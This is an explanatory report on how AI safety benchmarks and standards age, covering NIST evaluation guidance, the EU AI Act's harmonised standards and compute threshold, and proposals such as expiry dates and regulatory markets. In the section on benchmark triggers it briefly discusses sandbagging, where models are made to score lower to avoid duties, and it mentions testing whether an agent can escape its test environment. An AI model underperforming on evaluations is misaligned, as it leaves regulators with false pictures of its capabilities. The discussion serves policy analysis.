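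One study tested how easily safety scores change, using 160 harmful requests from the 2024 version of AIR-BENCH. Each of 11 models received every request in 20 versions, which differed in details such as the instructions or capital letters but kept the harmful content. The safety score varied between versions by at least 5 percentage points for most models, and by as much as 20 for Mixtral 8x7B. All 11 were small or medium-sized models that anyone could download, so the results may not apply to the leading commercial systems.

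Benchmarks still have some use despite these results. Suppose one model refuses between 75 and 95 per cent of harmful requests, depending on the wording, and another refuses between 20 and 40 per cent. Both ranges are wide, but a regulator would have good reason to keep the second model off the market. The regulator could also allow for the variation by basing the requirement on the worst result from the 20 versions.

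Stanovsky and colleagues themselves use test results to show that models are unsafe. This works because, as with ciphers, one successful attack proves a weakness, though many failed attacks don't prove security. A benchmark can therefore justify rejecting a model and show a regulator roughly what other developers have achieved, but it can't by itself justify approving a model. Duan would probably agree, since she calls benchmarks essential but insufficient for auditing.

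Even this weaker case for benchmarks assumes that models with better scores do less harm in use. To check this, a regulator would need to collect reports of real harm, because AI has nothing like the accident records that crash testers have.

Stanovsky and colleagues would instead regulate how people use AI. High-risk uses, such as medical diagnosis, would need human supervision and audits of what the system does. Lower-risk uses would carry warnings. Audits of real use would catch failures that a benchmark missed, but only after release, which could be too late to prevent catastrophic harm. Supervision also works only if people pay attention, and the researchers acknowledge that a human expert could end up approving the system's output without checking it.

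### Hidden questions and formal retirement

Keeping questions secret makes it harder for models to memorise the answers. NIST has launched a programme, AITE, that tests models on unseen data, starting with models that handle both images and text, according to PYMNTS. However, evaluators often have to send their questions to a model running on the developer's computers, so each test risks exposing the questions. Developers may also work out what kind of questions to expect. Akhtar and colleagues found no meaningful difference in saturation between benchmarks with public and private test questions, but only four of the 60 benchmarks they studied had private questions.

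Secrecy also prevents outsiders from finding mistakes. If the questions in SWE-bench Verified had been secret, nobody outside the evaluating organisation could have checked them. As a compromise, NIST suggests publishing only a representative sample of the tasks, and sharing transcripts of test runs where possible.

San Joaquin and colleagues propose a formal procedure for retiring benchmarks. They list seven possible grounds, including saturation, leaked questions, too many labelling errors and a task that no longer matters. A reviewer would assess the benchmark, publish a report with reasons and alternatives, and notify its users. The reviewer could retire all of it or only the faulty part, and its creators could appeal. Public bodies such as the EU's AI Office could keep official lists of retired benchmarks, which would be useful when the creators have lost interest. However, the proposal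 doesn't specify how high scores must be, or how many errors are needed, before a benchmark is retired, and developers who do well on the benchmark would probably contest those thresholds.

### What better statistics can repair

NIST's draft guidance AI 800-2, which was open for comment until the end of March 2026, covers benchmark evaluations in three parts: defining the objective and choosing benchmarks, running the tests, and analysing and reporting the results. If evaluators followed it, their results would be easier to interpret and reproduce. But the guidance is voluntary, and good reporting can't make up for questions that measure the wrong thing.

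A companion document, AI 800-3, deals with uncertainty. NIST's *New Report*, a summary from February 2026, explains that a score can describe a model's performance on the particular questions in a benchmark or estimate its performance on all questions of that kind. The estimate is more uncertain because the benchmark contains only a sample of those questions. Two models can therefore differ significantly on the benchmark but not on the wider range of questions.

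Suppose model A consistently answers 84 of a benchmark's 100 questions correctly and model B consistently answers 80. A is better on those questions but may not be better overall. If the models differ on only 12 questions, A is right on eight of them and B on four. Two equally good models that differed on 12 questions would split them at least this unevenly almost four times in ten. A regulator that set a pass mark of 82 would approve A and reject B, even though the gap could be due to which questions the benchmark happened to include.

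NIST recommends considering a statistical model that estimates both the difficulty of each question and the ability of each AI system. It tried this on 22 language models and three benchmarks. For one benchmark, GPQA-Diamond, the question writers' difficulty ratings were only weakly related to how difficult the questions were for the AI models. This method can help evaluators find faulty questions and often measures uncertainty more precisely, but it relies on more assumptions than a simple average.

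### Why an updated test breaks old comparisons

Replacing the questions regularly addresses both leaks and changing harms, and the *AIR-BENCH Live* project has automated much of the work. A program searches 16 sources of laws and AI policies, and a language model extracts the relevant clauses and assigns them to existing risks or proposes new ones. Other models write, criticise, rewrite and translate test requests. People can review the results at several stages. The 21 new categories came from 31 clauses, 17 of them American and six Chinese.

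This is much faster than revising a benchmark by hand, but it updates the test only after a government or international body has written about a harm. Almost all the work, including grading, also relies on closely related OpenAI models. If these models share a blind spot, they might neither write a question about a problem nor detect it in an answer.

The project also tested the same 14 models on the old and new questions, in English only. The results for six of them show how much an update can change a score.

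| Model | Score on the 2024 questions | Score on the new questions |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.90 | 0.91 |
| Kimi K2 | 0.81 | 0.62 |
| Grok 4.3 | 0.74 | 0.72 |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.70 | 0.61 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 0.69 | 0.49 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.67 | 0.65 |

Kimi K2 fell from fourth place to ninth among the 14 models. If a law had required a score of at least 0.65, ten models would have passed the old version and only six the new one, although none of them had changed. The regulator would have to decide whether to withdraw approval from the other four.

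Updating a benchmark also makes progress hard to measure. Suppose a developer's model scores 0.70 on the old questions and its successor scores 0.66 on the new ones. The new questions lowered scores by 0.06 on average, so the successor might be slightly safer. But the effect on individual models ranged from a loss of 0.20 to a gain of 0.03, so the successor might also be less safe.

Evaluators can solve much of this problem by running both versions on the same models for a while. They would need continued access to the older models, which developers often withdraw, and the old questions might already have leaked. Another solution is to keep some questions in every version, as exam boards do, and use them to put the scores on a common scale. NIST's method of estimating difficulty could help. However, the questions kept longest are also the most likely to leak, and models might then seem to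 improve when they had only memorised them.

Tests designed for a particular user make comparison harder still. The American National Standards Institute's *NIST Seeks Comments on New AI Evaluation Framework* (2026) describes a draft, AI 200-2, that would help organisations build their own evaluations instead of relying on a single test for everyone. A hospital could measure the risks to its own patients much better this way. But if every hospital used a different test, developers could not easily compete on the results, and a regulator would struggle to see what the best developers had achieved.

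## The EU AI Act: late standards and an ageing compute threshold

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, requires providers of "high-risk" systems, such as software that ranks job applicants, to manage risks, use suitable data and achieve an "appropriate" level of accuracy, but it sets no pass marks. The EU left it to private standards bodies to turn these duties into requirements an engineer could check, and the standards are late. To identify the most capable general-purpose models, the Act relies on the amount of computation used to train them, a measure that becomes less meaningful as training methods improve.

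### From a legal duty to a cited standard

Since 1985, EU product laws have stated "essential requirements" in general terms and left the technical details to European standards. The European Commission described the process in a February 2026 reply to the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions. The Commission sends the standards bodies a formal request, and they write a "harmonised standard" in response. For AI, the standards bodies CEN and CENELEC gave the work to JTC 21, a joint committee they had set up in 2021. Seven Commission officials observe the committee. They explain the law and point out problems, but they do not vote or draft.

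National standards bodies and other interested parties comment on a finished draft in a public enquiry, and the national bodies then normally hold a formal vote. The European Commission assesses the resulting standard and, if satisfied, publishes a reference to it in the EU's Official Journal. The presumption of conformity applies only once this reference is published and, as the Commission noted in its request, only to the essential requirements that the standard covers.

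If a company sells recruitment software and follows a cited standard on keeping logs, a regulator must presume that its logs are adequate. The presumption does not cover bias in the software's rankings.

The Commission assesses standards with a checklist agreed with CEN and CENELEC. A standard should leave no room for arbitrary choices, and its tests should be reproducible and show objectively whether a product complies. When about a dozen officials tried the checklist on all the draft AI standards in February 2025, they found problems with how detailed the requirements were and how the standards fitted together.

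### When a standard is missing or inadequate

As a fallback, the Act lets the Commission adopt its own technical rules, called common specifications, if the standards bodies refuse its request, miss the deadline or deliver something inadequate. A firm that follows these rules gets the same presumption of conformity. In February 2026 the Commission was worried about the delay, but it was not planning any common specifications "at this stage" and thought it might issue guidance instead. It would reconsider if the finished standards failed its assessment. The fallback therefore put little pressure on the committee to hurry.

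A standard can also lose its legal effect after it has been cited. The European Parliament or a member state can lodge a formal objection if it thinks the standard does not entirely satisfy the law, and the Commission then keeps, restricts or withdraws the citation. A researcher who finds a fault must first persuade a government or the Parliament to object.

As in American regulations, the citation refers to a particular edition of a standard, so following a new edition gives no presumption of conformity until the Commission has assessed and cited that edition.

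### Why the standards were late

The Commission first asked for AI standards in May 2023, more than a year before the Act entered into force, and replaced the request with an amended one in 2025. Some of the delay was probably unavoidable, because the committee had to start writing before the law was final.

Reusing an existing standard might have saved time. ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for managing AI, appeared in 2023, but the Commission judged it unsuitable for Article 17 of the Act, which requires providers to have a quality management system. It found that the standard and the Act differed fundamentally in their purpose and their definitions of "risk". ISO management standards generally treat risk as uncertainty about an organisation's own objectives, such as sales, whereas the Act is concerned with harm to people, such as unfair treatment by recruitment software.

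In October 2025 the technical boards of CEN and CENELEC adopted exceptional measures to have the standards ready by the end of 2026. CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* explains that a small group of already active experts would finish six of the most delayed drafts. The working groups would then make final comments on each draft. If a draft did well in the public enquiry, it could be published without a formal vote. The committee would deal with any comments in the next version, which it would start preparing immediately after publication.

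There is a good case for speed. A flawed standard that somebody is already revising may be better than none, because without standards every company and inspector has to decide independently what "appropriate" accuracy means, and small companies are least able to afford the legal advice. CEN and CENELEC also pointed out that the enquiry would remain open to all national members and stakeholders.

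Committee members outside the small drafting group have reason to object to the shortcut, because comments matter most while they can still change the text. Suppose a consumer organisation notices during the enquiry that a test misses a common form of bias. Under the normal procedure, the committee could correct the test before the final vote, and national bodies could vote against the standard if it did not. Under the shortcut, CEN and CENELEC would publish the standard with the faulty test, and firms that followed it would gain the presumption of conformity unless the Commission refused to cite it. A corrected edition would need its own enquiry, assessment and citation. By then, companies would have built products around the first edition and auditors would have learned it, which would start to lock in the faulty test.

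### The postponement of the high-risk duties

The EU also gave companies more time through *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), published on 24 July, nine days before the duties for most high-risk systems were due to apply. According to Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved* (2026), the new dates are 2 December 2027 for standalone systems (a 16-month delay) and 2 August 2028 for AI built into other products (a 12-month delay).

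According to the regulation's preamble, compliance was harder than expected because the standards were late and national authorities and assessment procedures were slow to be set up. When the Commission proposed the postponement, its vice-president Henna Virkkunen said it was "not about backing down from the rules". TRT World's *EU delays rollout of high-risk AI regulations until end of 2027* quotes her but also mentions media reports that large technology firms had lobbied for easier rules. These explanations can both be true, since the missing standards gave the lobbyists a respectable argument.

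Standards are voluntary, but the Ombudsman has observed that following a harmonised standard can in practice be the only way to demonstrate compliance. If so, applying the duties on time and leaving companies to find their own ways of complying would have exposed even careful companies to penalties they had no reliable way to avoid.

Some of the companies that must comply also help to write the standards, and the postponement gives them an incentive to delay that work. If compliance costs a company €2 million a year, a delay of 16 months saves it about €2.7 million. Nobody has shown that anyone deliberately slowed the committee down. The Commission's original proposal would have rewarded delay directly by linking the start of the duties to the availability of standards or other support. The fixed dates in the final law avoid this, although companies have now seen the EU move its dates once.

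The new timetable is still tight. In July 2026 the draft standards on risk management, cybersecurity and logging were in public consultation, and Danish Standards expected those on bias and data quality to follow in September. The first AI standard took about a year to go from enquiry draft to citation. At that pace, the Commission would cite the standards on bias and data quality around September 2027, about three months before the duties begin.

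### What the first standard requires

That first standard is EN 18286:2026, on quality management. The national bodies approved it in a formal vote, according to Danish Standards, so it did not take the shortcut. The vote closed on 11 June, according to iTeh Standards' catalogue entry *Artificial intelligence* (2026). Digital Policy Alert, which tracks technology policy, reports that the standard became applicable on 14 October, after the Commission cited it in Implementing Decision (EU) 2026/2274. The law firm Arthur Cox's bulletin *Horizon Scanner* (2026) confirms that providers who implement the standard will be presumed to meet Article 17.

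| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| May 2023 | The Commission makes its first request for AI standards |
| October 2025 | The committee completes its draft for public enquiry |
| June 2026 | National standards bodies approve the final text |
| July 2026 | CEN and CENELEC announce publication |
| October 2026 | The citation takes effect |
| December 2027 | Duties begin for standalone high-risk systems |

The enquiry draft covers the whole life of an AI system. A provider needs competent staff, clear responsibilities and a strategy for complying with the law. It must control how it designs, tests and changes the system, manage its data and suppliers, monitor the system after sale and report serious incidents. A provider that already has a quality system, such as a maker of medical devices, can add the new requirements to it instead of setting up separate procedures.

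EN 18286 is a management standard, and nothing in the draft's scope, definitions or clause headings suggests that it requires a particular level of measured safety. The draft says that quality can be understood as compliance with all the AI Act's requirements for providers. As is usual in management standards, it defines effectiveness as the extent to which an organisation carries out its planned activities and achieves its planned results.

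Under this definition, much depends on the plan. For example, one maker of recruitment software might plan to keep the difference between its error rates for men and women below 2 percentage points and achieve 1.8, while another allows itself 10 points and achieves 9. Both would be effective in the standard's sense, though the second product is much less fair. An inspector could argue that a 9-point gap breaks the Act, but would have to justify a stricter limit from another source, perhaps the future standard on bias.

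EN 18286 gives companies more legal certainty, but it changes very little in Duan's cycle because it produces no score on which developers could compete. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) says that the standard "changes everything", and CEN-CENELEC's *First Standard Approved under the AI Act* (2026), a contribution from the consumer organisation ANEC, expects stronger safeguards against unsafe, unfair or misleading AI.

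The draft also fits the Commission's own checklist badly. The checklist says that requirements should concern a product's design and properties, not a company's competence or resources, yet the draft has clauses headed "Competence" and "Resources". This was hard to avoid, since Article 17 regulates the company's procedures.

A standard that requires a company to validate its system, but sets no number and names no benchmark, has the advantage of not becoming obsolete when a benchmark saturates. Article 15 of the Act still requires providers to state their system's accuracy in the instructions for use, and requires the Commission to encourage the development of benchmarks. If providers of similar products reported accuracy in the same way, buyers could compare the products and regulators could see what was achievable.

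### The inquiry into who writes the standards

Corporate Europe Observatory, a group that investigates lobbying, complained that the public could not find out who sat on JTC 21 or read the minutes of its meetings. It also argued that large technology companies dominated the committee's work. In September 2025 the European Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, opened an inquiry. Her letter to the Commission, *How the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*, points out that the committee has to make broad choices about safety and fundamental rights as well as technical ones. The EU's Court of Justice had ruled in 2024 that harmonised standards form part of EU law and that there is an overriding public interest in disclosing them.

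The Commission replied that this ruling covers only standards that it has cited. It argued that drafts, minutes and agendas are not part of the law, since a draft has no legal effect. It also said that releasing them would harm the commercial interests of CEN and CENELEC, which sell standards through their members, and that anyone can comment during the public enquiry. The legal distinction may well be correct, but it means that outsiders see a text only after the committee has made most of its choices, and may never learn the reasons for them.

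The Commission had no official figures on the influence of large companies. It cited a March 2025 questionnaire in which civil society, public authorities, academics and "independents" made up more than half of the committee's experts. This does not settle the dispute, because an independent expert may be a consultant with corporate clients. For that reason, the complainant wanted consultants to disclose whom they represent. The number of experts is also a poor measure of influence, since someone paid by an employer to draft for months can contribute far more than a volunteer.

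The Commission pointed out that an association of small businesses leads the working group on quality management. The EU also helps fund groups that represent other interests. The European Trade Union Confederation, for example, receives about €366,000 a year, but this has to cover all its standards work, not only its work on AI.

In April 2026 the European Ombudsman acknowledged in *Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability* that the Commission had explained how it monitors the committee. She still wanted to know whether the Commission had legal means to require more openness from the standards bodies. On 27 November, in *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026), she asked the Commission to make the bodies' work more transparent. The Commission does not have to comply, because the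 Ombudsman cannot issue binding orders.

Openness also makes later revision easier. If the minutes show that a committee chose a test because nothing better existed in 2026, a reviewer in 2030 can check whether that is still true. Without a record, the reviewer has to guess why the test is there, and the easiest decision is to keep it.

### How the compute threshold ages

The Commission's request to CEN and CENELEC covers high-risk systems. The Act has separate rules for general-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots, and these rules are strictest for models with "systemic risk". Under Article 51, a model is in this class if it has "high-impact capabilities", which the Act defines as capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The Act presumes that a model has such capabilities if its training used more than 10<sup>25</sup> floating-point operations, the basic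 arithmetic steps of a computer.

A common approximation for the computation in training a language model is:

operations ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens of training text

Parameters are the numbers that training adjusts, and tokens are words or parts of words. Training a model with 200 billion parameters on 10 trillion tokens would take about 1.2 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations, just over the threshold. With half as many tokens, it would take 6 × 10<sup>24</sup> operations, and the presumption would not apply.

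A developer that crosses the threshold must notify the Commission, evaluate the model, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from cyberattacks. It may argue that its model is an exception. The Commission can also place a model in the class even if it is below the threshold.

Computation is a convenient trigger because a developer can estimate it before training begins, and a model cannot lower it by deliberately doing badly on a test. But it measures only how much work went into a model. As developers find better architectures and training data, they can reach the same capability with fewer operations. If efficiency improves by a factor g each year, the computation needed after t years is:

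10<sup>25</sup> / g<sup>t</sup>

| Years later | Efficiency improves threefold a year | Efficiency improves sixfold a year |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10<sup>25</sup> | 10<sup>25</sup> |
| 1 | 3.3 × 10<sup>24</sup> | 1.7 × 10<sup>24</sup> |
| 2 | 1.1 × 10<sup>24</sup> | 2.8 × 10<sup>23</sup> |
| 3 | 3.7 × 10<sup>23</sup> | 4.6 × 10<sup>22</sup> |

After two years of threefold improvement a year, a developer could match a model that had just crossed the threshold at the start, using about a ninth of the computation that triggers the presumption. If that capability was dangerous enough to justify the duties then, it would still be dangerous in the newer model.

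The Act's definition of high-impact capabilities, however, favours raising the threshold over time, because it compares a model with the most advanced ones. If the largest training run uses 5 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations in the first year and developers quadruple this every year, the largest run two years later uses 8 × 10<sup>26</sup>, which is 80 times the threshold of 10<sup>25</sup>. Many models above the threshold would then be far from the most advanced. The same threshold can therefore be too high to catch a given danger and too low to identify the leading models. The Commission has to decide which of these two purposes the threshold serves before it can decide whether to lower or raise it.

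A lower threshold could also cover models that are very weak by current standards. A limit of 2.8 × 10<sup>23</sup> operations, as in the sixfold case, would include GPT-3, which OpenAI trained in 2020 with about 3.1 × 10<sup>23</sup>. Training computation alone can't distinguish an efficient new model from an inefficient old one. It also doesn't reflect how a model is used after training, when the same model may solve harder problems if its developer lets it run longer on each answer.

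The EU expected the compute threshold to become outdated. Article 51 requires the Commission to amend it when necessary to reflect the state of the art, and lists algorithmic improvements and more efficient hardware as reasons. Better algorithms reduce the number of operations needed for a given capability, while more efficient hardware lets more developers reach the existing threshold by making each operation cheaper.

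The Commission makes the change through a delegated act, which takes effect unless the Parliament or the Council, which represents the member states, objects within three months (six if either asks for longer). As with adjustments under the ozone treaty, nobody has to pass a new law. However, the Commission decides when an amendment is needed, rather than following a schedule of scientific assessments like the treaty's.

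### Benchmarks as another trigger

The Act also allows benchmarks to be used to identify models with systemic risk. Under Article 51, evaluators should judge capabilities with suitable technical methods, "including indicators and benchmarks", and the Commission can add to these by delegated act. The article names no benchmark and sets no score. When the Commission designates a model itself, Annex XIII requires it to consider criteria that include benchmark results, the number of parameters, the quality or size of the training data, the computation used for training, the model's autonomy and tools, and the number of users. The Act presumes that a model has a high impact on the market if at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU have access to it.

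These criteria could correct the threshold in individual cases. If a small, efficient model did as well as the leading ones on a good test of dangerous capabilities, the Commission could designate it however little computation its training had used. But somebody would first have to notice the model and test it, whereas a developer whose model meets the computation threshold has to notify the Commission.

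Because a high score here brings extra duties, developers would have a reason to sandbag, or deliberately make their models score lower. A saturated benchmark would also fail to separate the strongest models from weaker ones. Suppose the best model scores 98 per cent and a much weaker one scores 97. The weaker model would seem to match the most advanced and might fall under the same duties. If the Commission then switched to a harder benchmark, the scores might be 60 and 15 per cent, and the weaker model would no longer qualify, although neither model had changed.

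The Joint Research Centre, the Commission's scientific service, has proposed using safety benchmarks to help evaluate systemic risks. This proposal is closer to what Duan had in mind, but the benchmarks would work better for checking whether a developer has met its duties than for deciding whether those duties apply. A developer could improve its model's score on a refusal test by adding a filter. If a good score removed the model from the systemic-risk class, the developer would no longer have to evaluate it or protect it from theft. Anyone who stole the model could run it without the filter.

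### "State of the art" in the Code of Practice

Until there are harmonised standards for general-purpose models, developers can use a Code of Practice to show they comply with the Act. Independent experts drafted the code, and the Commission published it in July 2025. Under its safety and security chapter, signatories whose models have systemic risk commit to writing a "state-of-the-art" framework for managing that risk and to carrying out model evaluations that are at least state of the art. In the code, the phrase means roughly the forefront of research, governance and technology, which is more demanding than ordinary best practice.

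Signatories are expected to use state-of-the-art methods, so if researchers discover a better way to test whether a model can help with a cyberattack, signatories should adopt it without waiting for an amendment to the code. A rule that named a benchmark in 2025 would have tied them to the old method. But nobody announces when a new method becomes state of the art, so a developer may say that it is still experimental. The AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, would then have to show otherwise.

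The code requires state-of-the-art work mainly in how developers assess and manage risk. Developers define their own risk tiers in terms of measurable capabilities and decide how much risk is acceptable, but they must justify these choices to the AI Office. Two developers could run the same excellent test, get the same worrying result and draw different conclusions because one had set a stricter limit in advance.

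The arrangement could still give regulators much of the information Duan wants them to have. Signatories must report their evaluations and safety measures to the AI Office, which can compare them and learn what the most careful developer does. But the public may see only a summary, so developers compete less for reputation. The ratchet effect could also discourage developers from reporting an unusually effective safeguard, since it might become the state of the art.

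The 2026 regulation uses the phrase slightly differently. It adds a ban on AI systems that produce intimate images of people without their consent, which can apply to a general image generator that lacks reasonable and adequate safeguards. According to the preamble, safeguards are adequate if they align with state-of-the-art measures and also "demonstrably prevent or sufficiently reduce" the chance of such images. A provider therefore needs evidence that its filter works, such as a test in which people try to get round it, and not only proof that everyone else uses the same filter. The EU has not said what failure rate would count as sufficient.

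## Ways to keep a standard revisable, and what they cost

The EU has not set a failure rate for image generators, so it has no figure that could become too lenient as filters improve, but inspectors also have no figure to check against. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) describes this as a general dilemma for AI standards. Specific requirements need revision as often as the technology changes. Abstract ones, which refer to "best practices" or the "state of the art", last longer but give users and auditors little guidance.

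Their report, which is about insuring AI agents, compares how four standards deal with hallucinations, the false statements that language models present as fact.

| Standard | How often it changes | What it says about hallucinations |
|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC 42001 | Probably every five years | Nothing specific, but organisations must define their own checks |
| NIST's AI Risk Management Framework | Every few years | Recommends safeguards |
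| STAR for AI | Unknown | Has a general check on a system's output |
| AIUC-1 | Every three months | Prescribes particular safeguards and requires independent tests |

Three of the report's authors, including the lead author, disclose that they work for the company that maintains AIUC-1. They also admit that AIUC-1 is more burdensome than the others and that companies that follow it have to keep up with changing requirements.

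### Regulating results instead of techniques

A performance standard partly avoids the dilemma because a developer can adopt a better technique without waiting for a rule change. Trout and colleagues compare asking whether a car has brakes with asking how far it travels before it stops, a question that still makes sense when somebody invents a new kind of brake.

China has a standard of this kind for chatbots and other generative AI. According to *Regulatory Markets* (Hadfield and Clark, 2023), a developer must compile at least 500 questions that its model should refuse and at least 500 that it should answer. The model has to refuse at least 95 per cent of the first set and no more than 5 per cent of the second, so it can't pass by refusing everything. The developer may use any filter or training method.

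The developer can also add questions about a new danger without amending the standard. But a developer that compiles its own questions can choose easy ones. The 95 per cent figure will look lax once ordinary models refuse 99 per cent, and somebody will then have to decide to raise it. Hadfield and Clark say that the standard's effect on the quality and cost of AI systems is still unknown.

Performance standards need revision less often than design standards. Their tests and pass marks still become outdated, though, and a bad test can shut out a better technique, as the American headlamp test did.

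### Leaving the details to another document

A law can set a general duty and leave the details to a separate standard, as in the EU. The duty can then stay the same for decades while engineers revise the standard. This fails if the details arrive late or if the duty demands so little that the details hardly matter. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, which CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026) summarises, requires large developers of the most advanced models to publish a safety framework describing their approach to incorporating national and international standards and the industry's agreed best practices. A new standard becomes relevant as soon as it appears, but a developer could presumably comply by explaining why it had adopted very little of the standard.

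A stricter law can require firms to follow the latest edition of a named standard. The standards body can then change the requirement just by publishing a new edition. This is the quickest way to update a binding rule, but it lets a private committee change the law. If the committee makes a mistake or gives in to its industry members, the result binds everyone at once. Some American state courts have rejected laws that delegate power this way, because legislators cannot have considered a text that did not exist when they voted.

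As a compromise, each new edition could become binding after six months unless the regulator objects. The regulator would then have to read each edition instead of writing it, but an overworked regulator might let a bad one through without reading it.

Another method, used in electrical codes, is to name an organisation that tests products. In 1894 American insurers founded Underwriters Laboratories (UL) to deal with fires caused by electrical equipment. Trout and colleagues explain that codes in the United States, Canada and Mexico now require certain products, such as fire sprinklers, to be certified by UL or another approved body. The body can improve its test without anyone having to amend the code.

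UL can also write a standard that the code later makes compulsory. In late 1996 it introduced one for arc-fault circuit interrupters, which cut the power when they detect dangerous sparking, and the US code required these devices from 1999. Trout and colleagues point out that home fires involving electrical failure fell by roughly 27 per cent, from over 63,000 in 1996 to about 46,000 in 2019. Moving from standard to requirement in three years is impressive, but the fall in fires is weaker evidence because the requirement mainly affected new wiring and much else in people's homes changed over those 23 years.

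### Setting a date for review or expiry

With a set review date, somebody has to look at a standard even if nothing has gone wrong. Trout and colleagues report that the length of task an AI agent can complete without help doubles about every four months. If that continued, agents would change greatly between reviews.

| Time between reviews | Growth in the length of tasks agents can complete |
|---|---|
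| 3 months | 1.7 times |
| 1 year | 8 times |
| 3 years | 512 times |
| 5 years | about 33,000 times |

The last two figures are extrapolations. Task length is also a poor measure of how outdated a safety test is, since a test for insults may remain useful while agents become much more capable. But five years is too long for a test of whether an agent can escape its testing environment.

A review can end with the old standard still in force, as the scheduled reviews of the DES cipher did three times. An expiry date is stronger because the standard lapses unless somebody renews it. It also means that a regulator's delay benefits firms that want no standard at all, rather than firms that like the old one, as it would under a review duty.

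Expiry dates also create a lot of work. Suppose an agency has 40 standards that each last two years, so 20 come up for renewal each year. If its staff can properly examine only 12 of them, the agency must let the other eight lapse or renew them without a proper examination. Good standards could lapse along with bad ones.

One solution is to specify what happens after the expiry date. The law could require developers to pay for a full independent evaluation of each model until the regulator approves a new benchmark. Since this would cost them more than an ordinary test, they would have a reason to help finish the new benchmark. But they would also have a reason to accept a poor one, so the regulator would need advice from people who don't have to pay for the evaluations.

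### Tightening a limit automatically

A rule can also set its future limits in advance, as Euro NCAP's 2026 ratings do with rising pass marks. For example, a law could allow models to answer up to 10 per cent of harmful test requests and reduce that limit by a fifth every year. The limit would fall to 8 per cent after one year, 6.4 after two and about 1.1 after ten. Developers would know what to prepare for, and anyone who wanted to stop the tightening would have to persuade the legislature to act.

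The schedule might require more than anyone can achieve, or too little if a much better filter appears. It also depends on the test staying the same. The average drop of 6 points on the new *AIR-BENCH Live* questions was three times the first year's cut from 10 to 8 per cent. The regulator could recalculate the schedule for each new set of questions, but the tightening would no longer be automatic.

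Tying the limit to the best current result avoids guessing what will be possible in ten years. But it brings back the ratchet effect.

### Publishing guidance before it is final

Regulators can act faster still by publishing guidance that nobody has to follow. One example is NIST's "zero drafts" project, which began in 2025 and which Trout and colleagues mention as a response to industry's demand for faster standards. NIST writes a preliminary text with advice from the public, then offers it to private standards bodies. The text is called a zero draft because it comes before a committee's own first draft. The committee can start from a complete proposal, but it must still follow its usual process and may change or reject the text.

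NIST also published voluntary practices on incidents in AI training and evaluation within months of the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face. A binding rule would almost certainly have taken much longer.

An agency's ability to publish practices quickly is weak evidence that developers who adopt them will have fewer incidents. Researchers could test this by comparing developers that adopt the practices with those that do not, before and after adoption. The results would be difficult to interpret, because developers that volunteer are probably more careful to begin with, and better monitoring could increase the number of recorded incidents while the real number fell.

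Provisional guidance can also stay in use after it has stopped being useful, as NIST's old password advice stayed in other organisations' rules. An early draft on AI testing could become permanent by accident if buyers wrote it into contracts. NIST could reduce this risk by printing an expiry date on each draft, but it could not make anyone obey the date.

### Competition between private regulators

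The most ambitious proposal, called a regulatory market, would give private companies a commercial reason to keep the rules up to date. Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar, and Jack Clark of the AI company Anthropic set out the idea in *Regulatory Markets for AI Safety* (2020) and developed it in *Regulatory Markets*. They think governments lack the technical skill to write detailed rules for AI, while industry standards bodies lack the democratic authority to decide which risks people should accept.

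Under their proposal, the government sets the outcome it wants and licenses several private regulators, which may be companies or non-profits. AI developers must buy the services of one regulator, but they can choose which one and switch later. Each regulator writes its own rules and tests, and can impose penalties. The government checks the results and can suspend or withdraw the licence of any regulator whose clients fall short of the required outcome.

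Hadfield and Clark describe how this could work for biological weapons. The government would require developers of the most advanced models to hire a licensed red-teaming company. An expert group would license only companies whose work gave high confidence that attackers could not use a model to help make certain toxins. The group would decide what "high confidence" meant and adjust the requirement as it learned more, perhaps adding specific measurements. The legislature would not have to vote each time attackers found a new technique.

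A private regulator that developed a cheaper or faster test could win clients, so it would have a reason to keep improving its methods. The government could also abandon a bad method without writing a new one. In another of Hadfield and Clark's examples, seven private regulators check facial recognition systems for fairness. Three inspect the training data, three run statistical tests on the results and one uses jury-like panels of people. A government that lost confidence in the panels could withdraw that regulator's licence, and developers could move to the other six.

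Private regulators are supposed to compete only on cost and efficiency, since each must achieve the outcome the government sets to keep its licence. The weakest point of the proposal is that the government may be unable to tell whether a regulator has achieved that outcome, in which case the cheapest way to win clients is to be lenient.

### What happened when food inspectors competed

Duan worried that auditors might compete in this way and cited research on food safety, where manufacturers already choose who inspects them. Retailers increasingly require suppliers to be certified, and one of the leading schemes is the British Retail Consortium's. In *Choosing Certifiers*, Bar and Zheng (2019) measured how lenient each certifier appeared from the share of high grades it had given in the preceding months. Manufacturers were more likely to choose certifiers that appeared lenient. They also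 preferred certifiers that were nearby or had audited them the year before.

American factories also tended to get higher grades in areas with more competition among certifiers, according to Zheng and Bar (2017), *Audit Grades in Food Safety Certification*. Zheng and Bar (2023), *Certifier competition and audit grades*, reached the same conclusion and warned of a potential conflict of interest. Between 2011 and 2015, 85 per cent of American grades were As, the highest available, according to *How Far is a Producer willing to go for a Certified Body?*, a summary from the AAEA, an association of agricultural economists. A retailer therefore could not usually have used grades to choose between two suppliers.

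These studies measure grades, not illness. A certifier might give many As because it is lenient, attracts well-run factories or teaches its clients to do better. Zheng and Bar also found that factories got lower grades the first time they were certified, which suggests that certification improves their practices. The research is good evidence that manufacturers look for high grades, but weaker evidence that competition makes food less safe.

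*Competitive Third-Party Regulation* (2014) describes a private auditor that rated the Peanut Corporation of America "superior" shortly before its products caused a salmonella outbreak that killed nine people. The case shows that a top rating can be unreliable, though a single case does not show that competition was to blame.

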